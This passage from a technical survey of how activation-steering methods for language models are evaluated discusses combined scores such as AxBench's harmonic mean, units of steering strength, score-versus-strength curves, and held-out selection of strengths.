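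Suppose method A either works perfectly or leaves a good answer without the concept, while method B always expresses the concept weakly. A has the higher arithmetic mean because it earns more points in total. B scores higher under the harmonic mean, which falls to zero when the concept is missing but drops only mildly when it is weak. The product also gives A's failures zero, but it lowers B's scores so much that A still ranks higher.

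A is better for someone who can generate several responses and keep the best one, while B is better for someone who needs the concept in every response, for example to keep a chatbot in character.

The harmonic mean is also 0 whichever of the three scores is 0, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gives an example in which the instruction is a word problem about quarterly profits and the target concept is accountability for one's actions. With CAA, the model worked on the problem without mentioning the concept, and scored 0 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency. With Linear AcT, it abandoned the problem and wrote about personal responsibility and society (1, 0, 2). Both responses have a harmonic mean of 0, although the CAA response is more useful to someone who needs the profits calculated. The paper's method,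 contrastive covariance steering (CCS), removes from a steering vector the directions along which examples of other concepts also vary. With CCS, the model gave an answer about the profits that mentions each quarter's accountability (1, 2, 2), for a harmonic mean of 1.5.

### Averaging before or after combining

A study can combine the ratings of each response and then average the results, or average each rating over all responses and then combine the averages. Suppose half the responses get (2, 0, 2) and half get (0, 2, 2). Every response has a rating of 0, so the mean of the harmonic means is 0. But the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

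AxBench combines the three ratings for each response before averaging across responses, so a reader cannot work out a method's overall score from its three average ratings. Averaging first never gives a lower result, and it can hide that the concept and the answer appear in different responses.

The usual score for TruthfulQA multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, so it can be above zero even when no answer is both. When asked who really collects baby teeth placed under a pillow, an unsteered Qwen3-8B replied that it had no comment, which counts as truthful but uninformative. If half of a model's answers were like this and the other half were informative but false, the score would be 50% × 50%, or 25%.

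Counting the replies that pass both tests avoids the problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this for 20-turn conversations, counting replies that score at least 1 on both concept and fluency. With CAA, 51% of replies in the first few turns passed on concept and 65% on fluency. From those figures alone, the share passing both could be anywhere from 16% to 51%, and it was actually 36%. By the last few turns, 50% still passed on concept, but only 10% passed both.

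### What an average of 0.9 can mean

An average overall score doesn't show whether a method's responses are mostly mediocre or a mix of successes and failures. Prompting averages 0.894 in AxBench. A method would get about the same average if 90% of its responses scored 1 on concept, relevance and fluency and the rest failed, or if 45% scored 2 on all three and 55% failed.

It does limit the share of failures, because a response that doesn't score 0 must score between 1 and 2. If $z$ is the share of responses that score 0 and $\bar S$ is the average, then

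$$1 - \bar S \;\le\; z \;\le\; 1 - \frac{\bar S}{2}$$

For prompting, somewhere between 11% and 55% of responses therefore had a zero on at least one rating. The bounds are 26% and 63% for LoReFT, 76% and 88% for difference in means, and 84% and 92% for sparse autoencoders.

Prompting's average score of 0.894 also combines results from two models of different sizes. Wu and colleagues report that prompting scored 0.698 and 0.731 on the two sets of concepts for Gemma-2-2B, but 1.075 and 1.072 on those for the larger Gemma-2-9B. LoReFT scored 0.701 and 0.722 on the smaller model and 0.777 and 0.764 on the larger one. Prompting's lead over LoReFT therefore comes almost entirely from the larger model.

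An unsteered model scores near zero on this scale because its answers, though relevant and fluent, usually lack the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports scores of 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.15 for Qwen3-8B and 0.17 for Gemma-2-9B. The scores are above zero presumably because some AxBench concepts, such as numerical values, appear in ordinary answers.

AxBench's results table doesn't include an unsteered model, so the bottom of its ranking is hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders average 0.165 there, about the same as the unsteered model in the other study. The supervised steering vector (SSV), which is trained to make the example responses more likely, averages 0.026, well below that. The two studies used different judges and mostly different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of these methods did no better than leaving the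 model unsteered.

A baseline near zero also makes percentage gains look large. CCS improved on the unsteered models by an average of 404% on AxBench, but by only 29% on a test of the Big Five personality traits. The unsteered models already scored between 61 and 68 out of 100 on the personality test, so a 404% increase was impossible.

### What win rates add

An average score doesn't show whether a method leads on many concepts or only a few. A method that scores 2 on a fifth of the concepts and 0 on the rest averages 0.4, and so does one that scores 0.4 on every concept. Compared with a third method that scores 0.2 on every concept, the first wins on 20% of the concepts and the second wins on all of them.

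AxBench always measures win rates against the sparse autoencoder. These win rates mostly rank the methods in the same order as the average scores. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, however, LoReFT has a slightly higher average than prompting (0.701 to 0.698) but a slightly lower win rate (88.9% to 90.0%). Full fine-tuning also has a win rate of 90.0% there, with an average of only 0.637, though its results cover only 20 concepts.

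Because ties count as half a win, a method that almost never works can still have a win rate of about a third. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, SSV averaged 0.001 over 2,500 responses. Any nonzero score is at least 1, so at most three responses scored above 0. Yet SSV's win rate against the sparse autoencoder is 32.0%. Nearly all of this must come from ties, so the two methods tied on about 64% of the concepts. On almost all of those, the sparse autoencoder must also have scored 0 on every held-out response.

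Reporting wins, ties and losses separately prevents this misreading. Reporting them for each rating also shows where a method with a better overall score did worse. In the human ratings from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, CCS had the better overall score on 58% to 67% of instructions, depending on the baseline. But people rated its response as less relevant than the unsteered model's on 41% of instructions, and as less fluent on 33%.

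### Keeping success and cost apart

The November 2026 study *Steerable by Design* plots the concept score against a separate measure of quality, the harmonic mean of relevance and fluency alone:

$$Q = \frac{2rf}{r + f}$$

On this plot, a good answer without the concept is at concept 0 and quality 2, and an output that repeats the concept in a loop is at concept 2 and quality 0. Both get an overall steering score of 0.

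The study uses the plot to compare Mancelle-3B, a model trained from the start with a separate input for steering, with ways of steering ordinary models. Prompting two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, gave concept scores similar to Mancelle's but better quality. Difference-in-means steering of a Pythia model came close to Mancelle's concept scores only at strengths where quality had collapsed. An overall score would have been low in that case and would not have shown that the concept was present. However, the quality measure doesn't distinguish fluent text on the wrong topic from gibberish on the right one, since both get a 0.

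A study can also set a minimum for fluency and relevance and then compare methods only on their concept ratings. For emotions and personality traits, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports each method's highest concept rating among the steering strengths that keep fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100. This is easy to interpret, but the cutoff is arbitrary and can change which method scores higher. On the personality traits, the paper's method, CCS, improves on the unsteered models by 29%, compared with 24% for Linear AcT. With a cutoff of 90, CCS improves on them by 17% and Linear AcT by 25%.

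That reversal is partly an artefact. At the higher cutoff, Linear AcT had no acceptable strength for one of the five traits on Gemma, so its average covers only the other four, while CCS passed on all five. The paper reports the same problem with thresholds on AxBench. With a cutoff of 1.6 out of 2 for relevance and fluency, every method passed on only 11 of 50 concepts, and at 1.7 there were none. A threshold can remove from the average failures that a harmonic mean would count as zeros.

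Steering can also have side effects that the judge doesn't score. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) lists TruthfulQA scores beside the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. On a Qwen model that scored 67.5% unsteered, ITI raised the score to 67.8% and CAA to 69.1%, but CAA shifted the probabilities about 11 times as much as ITI did. Whether the extra 1.3 points are worth the larger shift depends on the use, and a combined score would fix that tradeoff without showing it to the reader.

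### Miscalibration and side effects

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument against single scores. It studies models that rewrite text according to a prompt, rather than activation steering, but both tasks involve changing one property of a text while leaving others alone. The paper distinguishes two faults that a single score can hide: miscalibration, which means changing the requested property too much or too little, and side effects, which are changes to properties the user didn't mention.

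One evaluation scores each text from 0 to 1 on four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text is then a point in four-dimensional space. If $z_0$ is the original text, $z^*$ the requested result and $\hat z$ the model's output, the steering error is the distance $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$. This error has one part along the requested change, $z^* - z_0$, and another at right angles to it. Miscalibration is the length of the first part divided by the length of the requested change. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the length of the second part divided by the length of the actual change, $\hat z - z_0$.

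Suppose a user wants to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.2 to 0.7 and leave its formality at 0.4.

| Output | Reading difficulty | Formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a change | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Right change, but also more formal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 |

The two outputs have the same steering error, but a stronger request might fix the first and probably would not help with the second.

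The distinction also mattered in real results, where larger Llama models had much lower miscalibration but nearly the same steering error. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.455 for one with 70 billion. Side effects remained severe, with a median orthogonality of 0.718 for the best model in the family. For example, when asked only to make a text harder to read, the models tended to make it more formal as well.

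AxBench's ratings can miss some unwanted effects of steering. The concept score has no level for too much of a concept, so excess lowers a rating only if it harms relevance or fluency. A steering vector that also makes every answer more formal may not lower any of the three ratings.

### The case for a single score

Separate scores often don't produce a ranking, because one method may lead on concept and another on fluency. A single score ranks every pair of methods by a formula that readers can at least check. It also keeps broad comparisons short. For example, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used the AxBench score to compare methods for steering feedback on student code towards six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. Their method came first on five of the six, leading by 0.07 points on "create" but only 0.01 on "evaluate", which the unsteered model already tended towards.

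A single score is even more necessary for tuning steering strength than for ranking methods. Researchers who chose a strength by concept score alone would often pick one that ruins the text, and those who used only relevance and fluency would tend to pick no steering at all. Even *Steerable by Design*, which reports concept and quality separately, uses the harmonic mean of concept and fluency to choose each method's strength for its robustness tests.

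Experiments by Chang and colleagues support using a combined target, although the researchers argue for separate reporting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to change reading difficulty or formality, rewarding it for reducing either one fault or the whole steering error. The table gives the average results.

| Training reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
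| None (original model) | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training against one fault made the other worse. Side effects are especially easy to avoid by returning the text unchanged, which the original model did for 13.2% of the prompts. Training to reduce the whole error stopped this copying and cut the error by more than half, but side effects stayed at about their original level.

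Researchers can tune a method on one combined score and still publish the separate ratings. When concept, relevance and fluency are each rated from 0 to 2, the most useful format is a count of the method's responses with each of the 27 possible combinations of ratings. Readers can then apply any of the formulas above and see which ratings caused the zeros in the combined score.

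## What steering strength means and how scores respond to it

Steering strength has no standard unit. A coefficient of 10 can be moderate in one model and negligible in another, because its effect depends on the magnitudes of the steering vector and the activations it changes. Comparing two methods at "the same strength" therefore requires knowing what the coefficient multiplies in each.

### Units of strength

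Four units are common for steering strength. In the table, $\lVert h \rVert$ is the norm (length) of the activation, and $\hat w$ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1.

| Unit | Steered activation | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha w$ | Multiples of the steering vector, whatever its length |
| Factor $k$ times a maximum activation $m$ | $h + k\,m\,\hat w$ | Multiples of the concept's strongest natural occurrence |
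| Relative size $c$ | $h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat w$ | Share of the activation's own length |
| Rotation angle $\theta$ | $h$ turned by $\theta$ within a plane | Change of direction, with the length kept |

Raw coefficients are the hardest measure of steering strength to compare. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested difference-in-means vectors in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the same coefficient, the added vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the researchers used raw units and one fixed setting for all five models. This trend depended on the raw units, the fixed setting and the measure of success, and it disappeared when the researchers corrected any one of the three.

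The same problem arises between layers of one model. Activation norms in Gemma-2-2B grow with depth, and *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason the same coefficient has different effects at different layers. Large coefficients did the most harm in early layers, where the norms are small.

Steering coefficients can differ greatly between model families. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 for sparse autoencoder features in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. Longer activations in Gemma are a more likely cause than the paper's main explanation, which is that the feature vectors follow different length conventions. The paper's formula divides each vector by its length first, which removes any difference in vector length.

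AxBench uses the second unit. For a difference-in-means vector, a token's activation is the dot product $h \cdot \hat w$, which measures how far $h$ already extends in the concept's direction, and $m$ is the largest activation in a set of example texts. Steering at a factor of 1 therefore adds as much of the direction as the token with the largest activation had. The supervised steering vector keeps its learned length because it was hard to steer with at length 1, so its factors aren't comparable with those of the other methods.

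The added vector's size can be defined relative to the activations in two ways. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the vector to each token's own activation, while Raj divides the vector's length by the average activation length at the layer. The average is a good substitute for each token's own activation length only where those lengths are similar. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that activation lengths vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models.

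*Angular Steering* (2025) uses the fourth unit. It rotates the activation within a fixed plane, which ideally contains the concept's direction, and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to that plane unchanged.

### Converting one example

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a vision-language model, reports average activation lengths of about 244 to 391 at three layers and steering vector lengths of 33 to 59. If an activation has length 300 and a steering vector has length 45, both within those ranges, a raw coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 2 × 45 = 90, so its relative size is 90/300, or 0.30.

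If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the result has a length of $\sqrt{300^2 + 90^2}$, or 313, so steering has made the activation 4% longer and turned it by about 17 degrees. At a layer where activations have a length of 600, the same coefficient gives a relative size of 0.15 and a turn of about 9 degrees. The coefficient would have to be 4 at that layer to match the first layer's relative size.

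A relative size of 1 is a very strong intervention. In the example, it requires a coefficient of 6.7 and turns the activation by 45 degrees. *FearCaut-Qwen* rejects the full activation length as a unit because it is roughly seven times larger than any contrast in the study's data. This is an argument against strengths near 1, but a researcher can still use the same unit with fractions such as 0.1.

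### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can also clamp a feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. Anthropic's experiments mostly steered this way, while AxBench's main results come from addition. If $z$ is the feature's current activation and $d$ its vector, the clamping formula in Wu and colleagues simplifies to

$$h' = h + (k\,m - z)\,d$$

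Clamping is a form of addition whose strength changes from token to token. If the target value $k\,m$ is 10, a token where the feature is inactive gets 10 units of $d$, one where it is at 8 gets 2, and one where it is at 15 loses 5. Clamping to zero removes the feature wherever it was active, whereas adding zero leaves the model unchanged.

Clamping did worse than addition in AxBench, with an average overall score of 0.088 compared with 0.165. A variant of clamping that only raises the feature scored 0.090, so the lower score doesn't come mainly from tokens where clamping lowers the feature. Clamping's score rose with model size, from about 0.06 on the 2-billion-parameter model to about 0.12 on the 9-billion-parameter one.

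The clamping factors ranged from 0.4 to 100, and the smallest affected the ratings much as the largest did, raising concept scores and lowering relevance. A low clamping factor can therefore have a strong effect, and a curve of scores against clamping strength can't be read like one for steering by addition.

### How ratings change with strength

For every steering method in AxBench, instruction relevance fell steadily as the steering factor rose. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layer of each model, but rose more or less throughout in the later layer. Researchers who steered only at the later layer could conclude that stronger steering always brings out more of the concept.

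*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) provides the broadest set of curves by type of behaviour. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, with raw coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours were personas such as pirates and vegans, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, styles and formats, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

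Trait expression rose with the steering coefficient, peaked at low to moderate values, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient increased and approached zero at the top of the range. The peak in trait expression was highest for personas and style, lower and earlier for personality traits and misaligned behaviours, and lowest for public figures. A few traits, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

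The shape of these curves is more certain than the ranking of behaviour types. In the same study's category averages, personality traits score higher than personas (90.8 against 67.1), but their peaks rank in the opposite order.

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to compute the vector. For the vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from many examples kept improving at higher ones. They conclude that more data permits stronger steering. But the average difference between positive and negative activations also shrank as they added examples. If they didn't rescale the vectors, a coefficient of 8 on a shorter vector may steer no more strongly than a coefficient of 5 on a longer one, so differences in vector length could explain part of the finding.

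### A theory of the curves

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives such curves mathematically for a model simple enough to solve. The paper divides the vocabulary into concepts of equal size that share no tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. The model learns a vector $h$ for each context, multiplies it by a matrix to get a logit for every token, and reproduces the training probabilities exactly.

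Steering adds $\alpha$ times a difference-in-means vector to $h$. Since a logit is a log-probability plus a constant, the probability of token $z$ becomes

$$p_\alpha(z) \;\propto\; p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the contexts that express the concept minus its average in those that don't. The table applies this to an invented vocabulary of three tokens, steered towards joy, with $M$ equal to 2 for "joy", 1 for "smile" and 0 for "the".

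| Strength | "joy" | "smile" | "the" | Both joy words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 9.6% | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 16.5% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 13.9% | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average, and that average rises with strength. Most tokens therefore rise, peak and fall, as "smile" does here, and only those with the highest $M$ keep rising. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. At strengths between these peaks, the concept is likely but the model can still produce several different words. The positions of the peaks depend on the context, so the best strength varies from prompt to prompt.

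The probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve, like the last column. The cost follows a different one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on the training data:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\;\alpha^2$$

The bar denotes an average over contexts, and the approximation holds only near zero. There is no linear term because the unsteered model already fits the data perfectly, so any steering worsens the fit. Doubling a small strength roughly quadruples this worsening, while the concept's probability at first grows only in proportion to strength. The first small increases in strength therefore worsen the fit least for the probability they add, which is a reason to test several low strengths.

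### Why very strong steering erases the prompt

Unlike the simple model, a real language model normalises the activation before each layer's computations and before the final conversion to logits. This rescaling keeps the amount each layer adds to the residual stream bounded, however large $\alpha$ becomes. The added vector grows with $\alpha$ and eventually becomes much larger than both the original activation and the later layers' contributions. The final normalisation then removes the vector's length and leaves only its direction.

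At that point the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the steering vector, whatever the user asked, and the cross-entropy levels off instead of rising forever. This result would lead us to expect a relevance rating near zero at the top of a strength range.

### How the predictions held up

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to one with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. For the concept curves, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used Gemma 3 12B to label the concept as present or absent in each one. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

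The cross-entropy curves matched the predictions best, with a U shape around zero steering strength in every model and a plateau at large strengths. The probabilities of individual tokens mostly rose and fell as predicted. The concept curve was S-shaped in most cases, but less clearly so for difficult concepts such as lying and for steering in early layers. Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

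As steering strength increased, some scores rose, dipped and rose again. For a small Gemma model steered towards evil, the first rise was a judging error, because weak steering produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Prompting the judge with examples of what not to count removed most of the false peak.

In the theory, the concept keeps rising as steering strength increases, but Bas and Novak, who used a different measure, found an inverted U. A response that repeats "joy" forever has the maximum amount of the concept in the theory, and the judge's instructions in these tests accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense. A rubric that requires natural use of the concept, like AxBench's, lowers the rating of such a response. The rubric may therefore explain part of the fall at high strengths, but not all of it, because Wu, Zhao and Chen also found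 an inverted U without a judge, in the log-probabilities of target words relative to control words.

### What to hold equal in a comparison

A study that compares two steering directions has to apply them with comparable force. The simplest way is to give the added vectors equal length. Raj compared behaviour vectors with random vectors of equal length to check that the behaviour vectors do more than disturb the model, and the random vectors had almost no effect on the target behaviours. But two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that features cluster in activation space, so a move towards a crowded region disturbs many of them at once. They estimate this unintended change from how activations are distributed on ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-14B, this estimate's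 correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 across six benchmarks.

Matching the angle is a better choice if an activation's direction, rather than its length, encodes the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva found good evidence that it does. Classifiers trained on activations rescaled to length 1 recognised truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well as classifiers trained on the original activations, while classifiers trained only on the lengths did little better than guessing.

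They then compared steering methods on seven models at matched angles. If a method applies one fixed strength, they adjusted it until the average cosine between the steered activations and the concept's direction reached a target, such as 0.7. Two of the methods produced activations that pointed in the same direction at each token and differed only in length, because one restored the original length and the other let the activation grow. At high targets, restoring the length led to much higher perplexity on fixed text and lower accuracy on a knowledge test.

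In a further test at a cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed task scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Matching the angle therefore roughly equalises the intended effect, but the damage can still vary with activation length, so a study that matches angles should also report the lengths.

A third option is to match how much steering changes the model's output on unrelated prompts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For a vector $v$ of length 1 and a small coefficient $c$, the divergence is approximately

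$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. If the output is four times as sensitive along one vector as along another by this measure, equal lengths give the first vector four times the divergence. Matching the divergence means halving its coefficient.

Luo and colleagues adjust the coefficient until the average divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11, then measure the target behaviour. On Qwen3-14B, a CAA vector against sycophancy shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits, while 95% of random directions with matched divergence had an effect below 2.35. The CAA vector's lead was much smaller over random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most, 95% of which had an effect below 3.84.

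Of the three quantities, only the divergence can also be measured for prompting and fine-tuning, because it requires only output probabilities. Comparing at equal divergence works well for testing whether a direction is specific to its concept, but less well for judging which method is more useful, since a user would run each method at its best setting.

### Grids that miss the best range

Researchers look for a strength that works by testing a list of values, called a grid, and they can miss it if the steps are too large. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) added three features at once in steps of 500. On prompts unrelated to the features, 2.8% of the unsteered completions contained words from the target group. At a coefficient of 500, the share rose to 88.9%, and a filter for degenerate text flagged none of the completions. At 1,000, the filter flagged all of them, and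 the share fell back to 2.8%. A grid with only 0 and 1,000 would have suggested that the features only degrade the text.

Even the step from a strength of 500 to 1,000 is large. The average cosine between steered and unsteered activations was 0.68 at 500 and 0.45 at 1,000, or angles of about 47 and 63 degrees. The best balance could lie anywhere between those two strengths, or below 500.

A grid can also cover the wrong range. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same list of coefficients was too strong at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, where it applied about 2.5 times as much force as at layer 22 and the text became incoherent. It was too weak at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, where most features needed larger coefficients than any on the list.

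Relative units reduce this problem but don't remove it. Wu, Zhao and Chen first tested all five Qwen3 models at a relative size of 1 and at the same relative depth. The share of concepts that passed their test for a specific effect ranged from 0.25 to 0.88, with no consistent trend by model size. In a larger test that chose the layer and strength for each model separately, the share ranged from 0.71 to 1.00.

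This problem is most likely in comparisons between different kinds of methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tried relative sizes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for methods that add a vector. But it had to sweep a mixing weight for methods that move an activation part of the way towards a new one, and an angle for a method that rotates the activation. Giving every method the same number of settings doesn't guarantee that each grid covers its method's useful range equally well.

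A study can check its grid of strengths by reporting where in the grid each method did best. If the best strength is the lowest or highest one tried, the optimum may lie outside the grid. Bas and Novak's lowest coefficient was 1, and most of their personas scored lower on the trait as the coefficient rose, so some may have scored highest at a coefficient below 1. If scores change sharply between neighbouring strengths, the grid needs more points there. If the study also reports the average activation length and the length of the steering vector, other researchers can convert the strengths and repeat the comparison on another model.

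## Choosing the strength at which a method is judged

Testing a method at several strengths gives a score for each strength, but a ranking needs one score per method, so researchers need a rule for choosing which strength to use. The choice of rule can matter more than the differences between methods. It determines how closely a method may be fitted to each task, and it can let a method score higher by chance, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

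### Four rules and their users

The table gives invented overall steering scores for one method, on two concepts with two prompts each.

| Concept and prompt | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing, first prompt | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sailing, second prompt | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sarcasm, first prompt | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Sarcasm, second prompt | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.88 | 1.30 | 0.88 |

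With one strength per method, the researcher picks strength 2 and reports 1.30. This suits a developer who sets the strength once and uses it for every concept. With one strength per concept, sailing gets strength 1, sarcasm gets strength 3, and the method scores 1.75. This assumes the user can try a few prompts for each new concept and rate the results.

If the researcher chooses a strength for each prompt by taking the best number in each row, the score rises to 1.88. This rule is called an oracle because it requires knowing how good each answer is before choosing the strength. A real user would have to generate an answer at every strength and rate them all. There is still a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt, since in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues the best strength depends on the context. A score obtained with a different strength for each prompt is fair if the method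 calculates the strength from the prompt alone, before generating any text.

The fourth rule is to steer as strongly as a quality limit allows, which suits a user who can tolerate only limited damage. *LocUS* (2026) accepts a strength only if perplexity on Wikipedia text at most doubles and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stays at 99% or more of its unsteered value. It then uses the accepted strength with the best result on the target. If only strength 1 met the limit in the invented example, the method would score 0.88. Heyman and Vandeputte instead adjust the strength until the text reaches a set level of coherence.

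### The best of 14 noisy scores

AxBench uses one strength per concept. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths on one set of five instructions, choose the one with the highest overall score, and then score it on a second set of five.

A worked example shows why the second set is needed. Suppose a method has a true score of 0.5 at all 14 strengths, so the choice of strength makes no difference. The scores of single responses have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the noise is independent. An average of five responses then has a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.36. The largest of 14 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.70 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the apparent winner is

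$$0.5 + 1.70 \times \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.11$$

The normal distribution is an approximation, because AxBench scores take only a few values. If 69.5% of responses score 0, 11% score 1 and 19.5% score 2, the mean and standard deviation are the same as before, and the exact answer is 1.16.

Averaging over 500 concepts does not help, because it happens for every concept. Without the second set of instructions, this mediocre method would appear to beat prompting, which scores about 1.07 on the larger Gemma model. The table uses the normal approximation to show how the winner's expected score depends on the number of strengths and responses. The true score is 0.5 throughout.

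| Responses per strength | 1 strength | 5 strengths | 14 strengths | 20 strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

These figures are close to a worst case. AxBench tests all 14 strengths on the same five instructions, so an instruction that happens to suit the concept raises all the scores and doesn't affect which strength scores highest. Luck also matters less when one strength is clearly better than the others.

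The problem is worst for the per-prompt oracle, which may have only one response per strength. With the proportions above, the best of 14 responses would average 1.95 out of 2, even though no strength is better than any other. A user who generated 14 responses and kept the best would get some of that gain, but could do the same with a prompted model.

### What a held-out half leaves unsolved

Scoring on new instructions removes the inflation, because luck on the first five responses doesn't affect the next five. In the example, the expected held-out score is the correct value, 0.5.

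The choice of strength remains noisy. Suppose one of the 14 strengths has a true score of 0.8 and the other 13 have 0.5. With five responses per strength, the best one is chosen only about 24% of the time, and the expected held-out score is 0.57. That is a fair estimate of what a user would get by choosing on five responses, but it is well below the 0.8 the method can reach at its best strength. Real scores usually change more gradually from one strength to the next, so choosing a strength close to the best one lowers the score less than it does here. But for a method that rarely works, all 14 strengths may score 0 on the five selection instructions, which makes the choice arbitrary.

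Cross-validation uses the same responses more efficiently. *Steering LLMs?* generates 20 responses at each of 20 strengths and divides the instructions into four parts. It chooses the strength on three parts and scores it on the fourth, rotating the parts until each has been used once for scoring. It repeats this with 10 random divisions and averages the results. Each choice uses 15 responses per strength, which in the example above would raise the good strength's chance of being chosen to about 43% and the expected held-out score to 0.63.

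Repeating the division makes the result depend less on which instructions fell into which part, but it adds no new data. Different divisions can also lead to different strengths, so the final score describes the selection procedure more than any one strength. *Steering LLMs?* chooses a strength for each feature and presents this as a change from AxBench, which it describes as using one value for all features. However, Wu and colleagues state in the AxBench paper that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

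Other studies have different ways of separating the data used to choose settings from the data used for scoring. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) studies conflicts between a system prompt and a user, such as when the system prompt demands at least 10 words and the user asks for at most three. It chooses its settings on 30 invented conflicts that appear in neither of its two test benchmarks. This approach guards against fitting the settings to a benchmark, but it works only if the invented conflicts resemble the real ones.

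*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, sets aside half its questions for choosing the strength. It picks the strength at which a vector's effect differs most from the average effect of 10 random vectors at the same strength. It repeats this with five random seeds and keeps the strength chosen most often, which makes a chance peak in a single run less likely to determine the choice. However, 12 to 15% of the test questions had also been used to choose the strength.

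A held-out test can also check whether an existing result depended on tuning. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compares vectors built from activations at the end of the prompt with vectors averaged over the answer. The researchers split the questions at random five times, each time choosing the layers and the strength on one part and testing on the other. On the held-out part, the alternatives to answer-averaged vectors still led by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a Llama model and 0.29 to 0.41 on a Qwen model.

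### One setting for every situation

Ding, Hu and colleagues argue in their benchmark paper *FaithSteer-BENCH* (March 2026) that nobody will readjust a deployed steering method for every new kind of prompt. They therefore choose one strength for each method and model, using calibration data separate from the test questions, and then keep it fixed.

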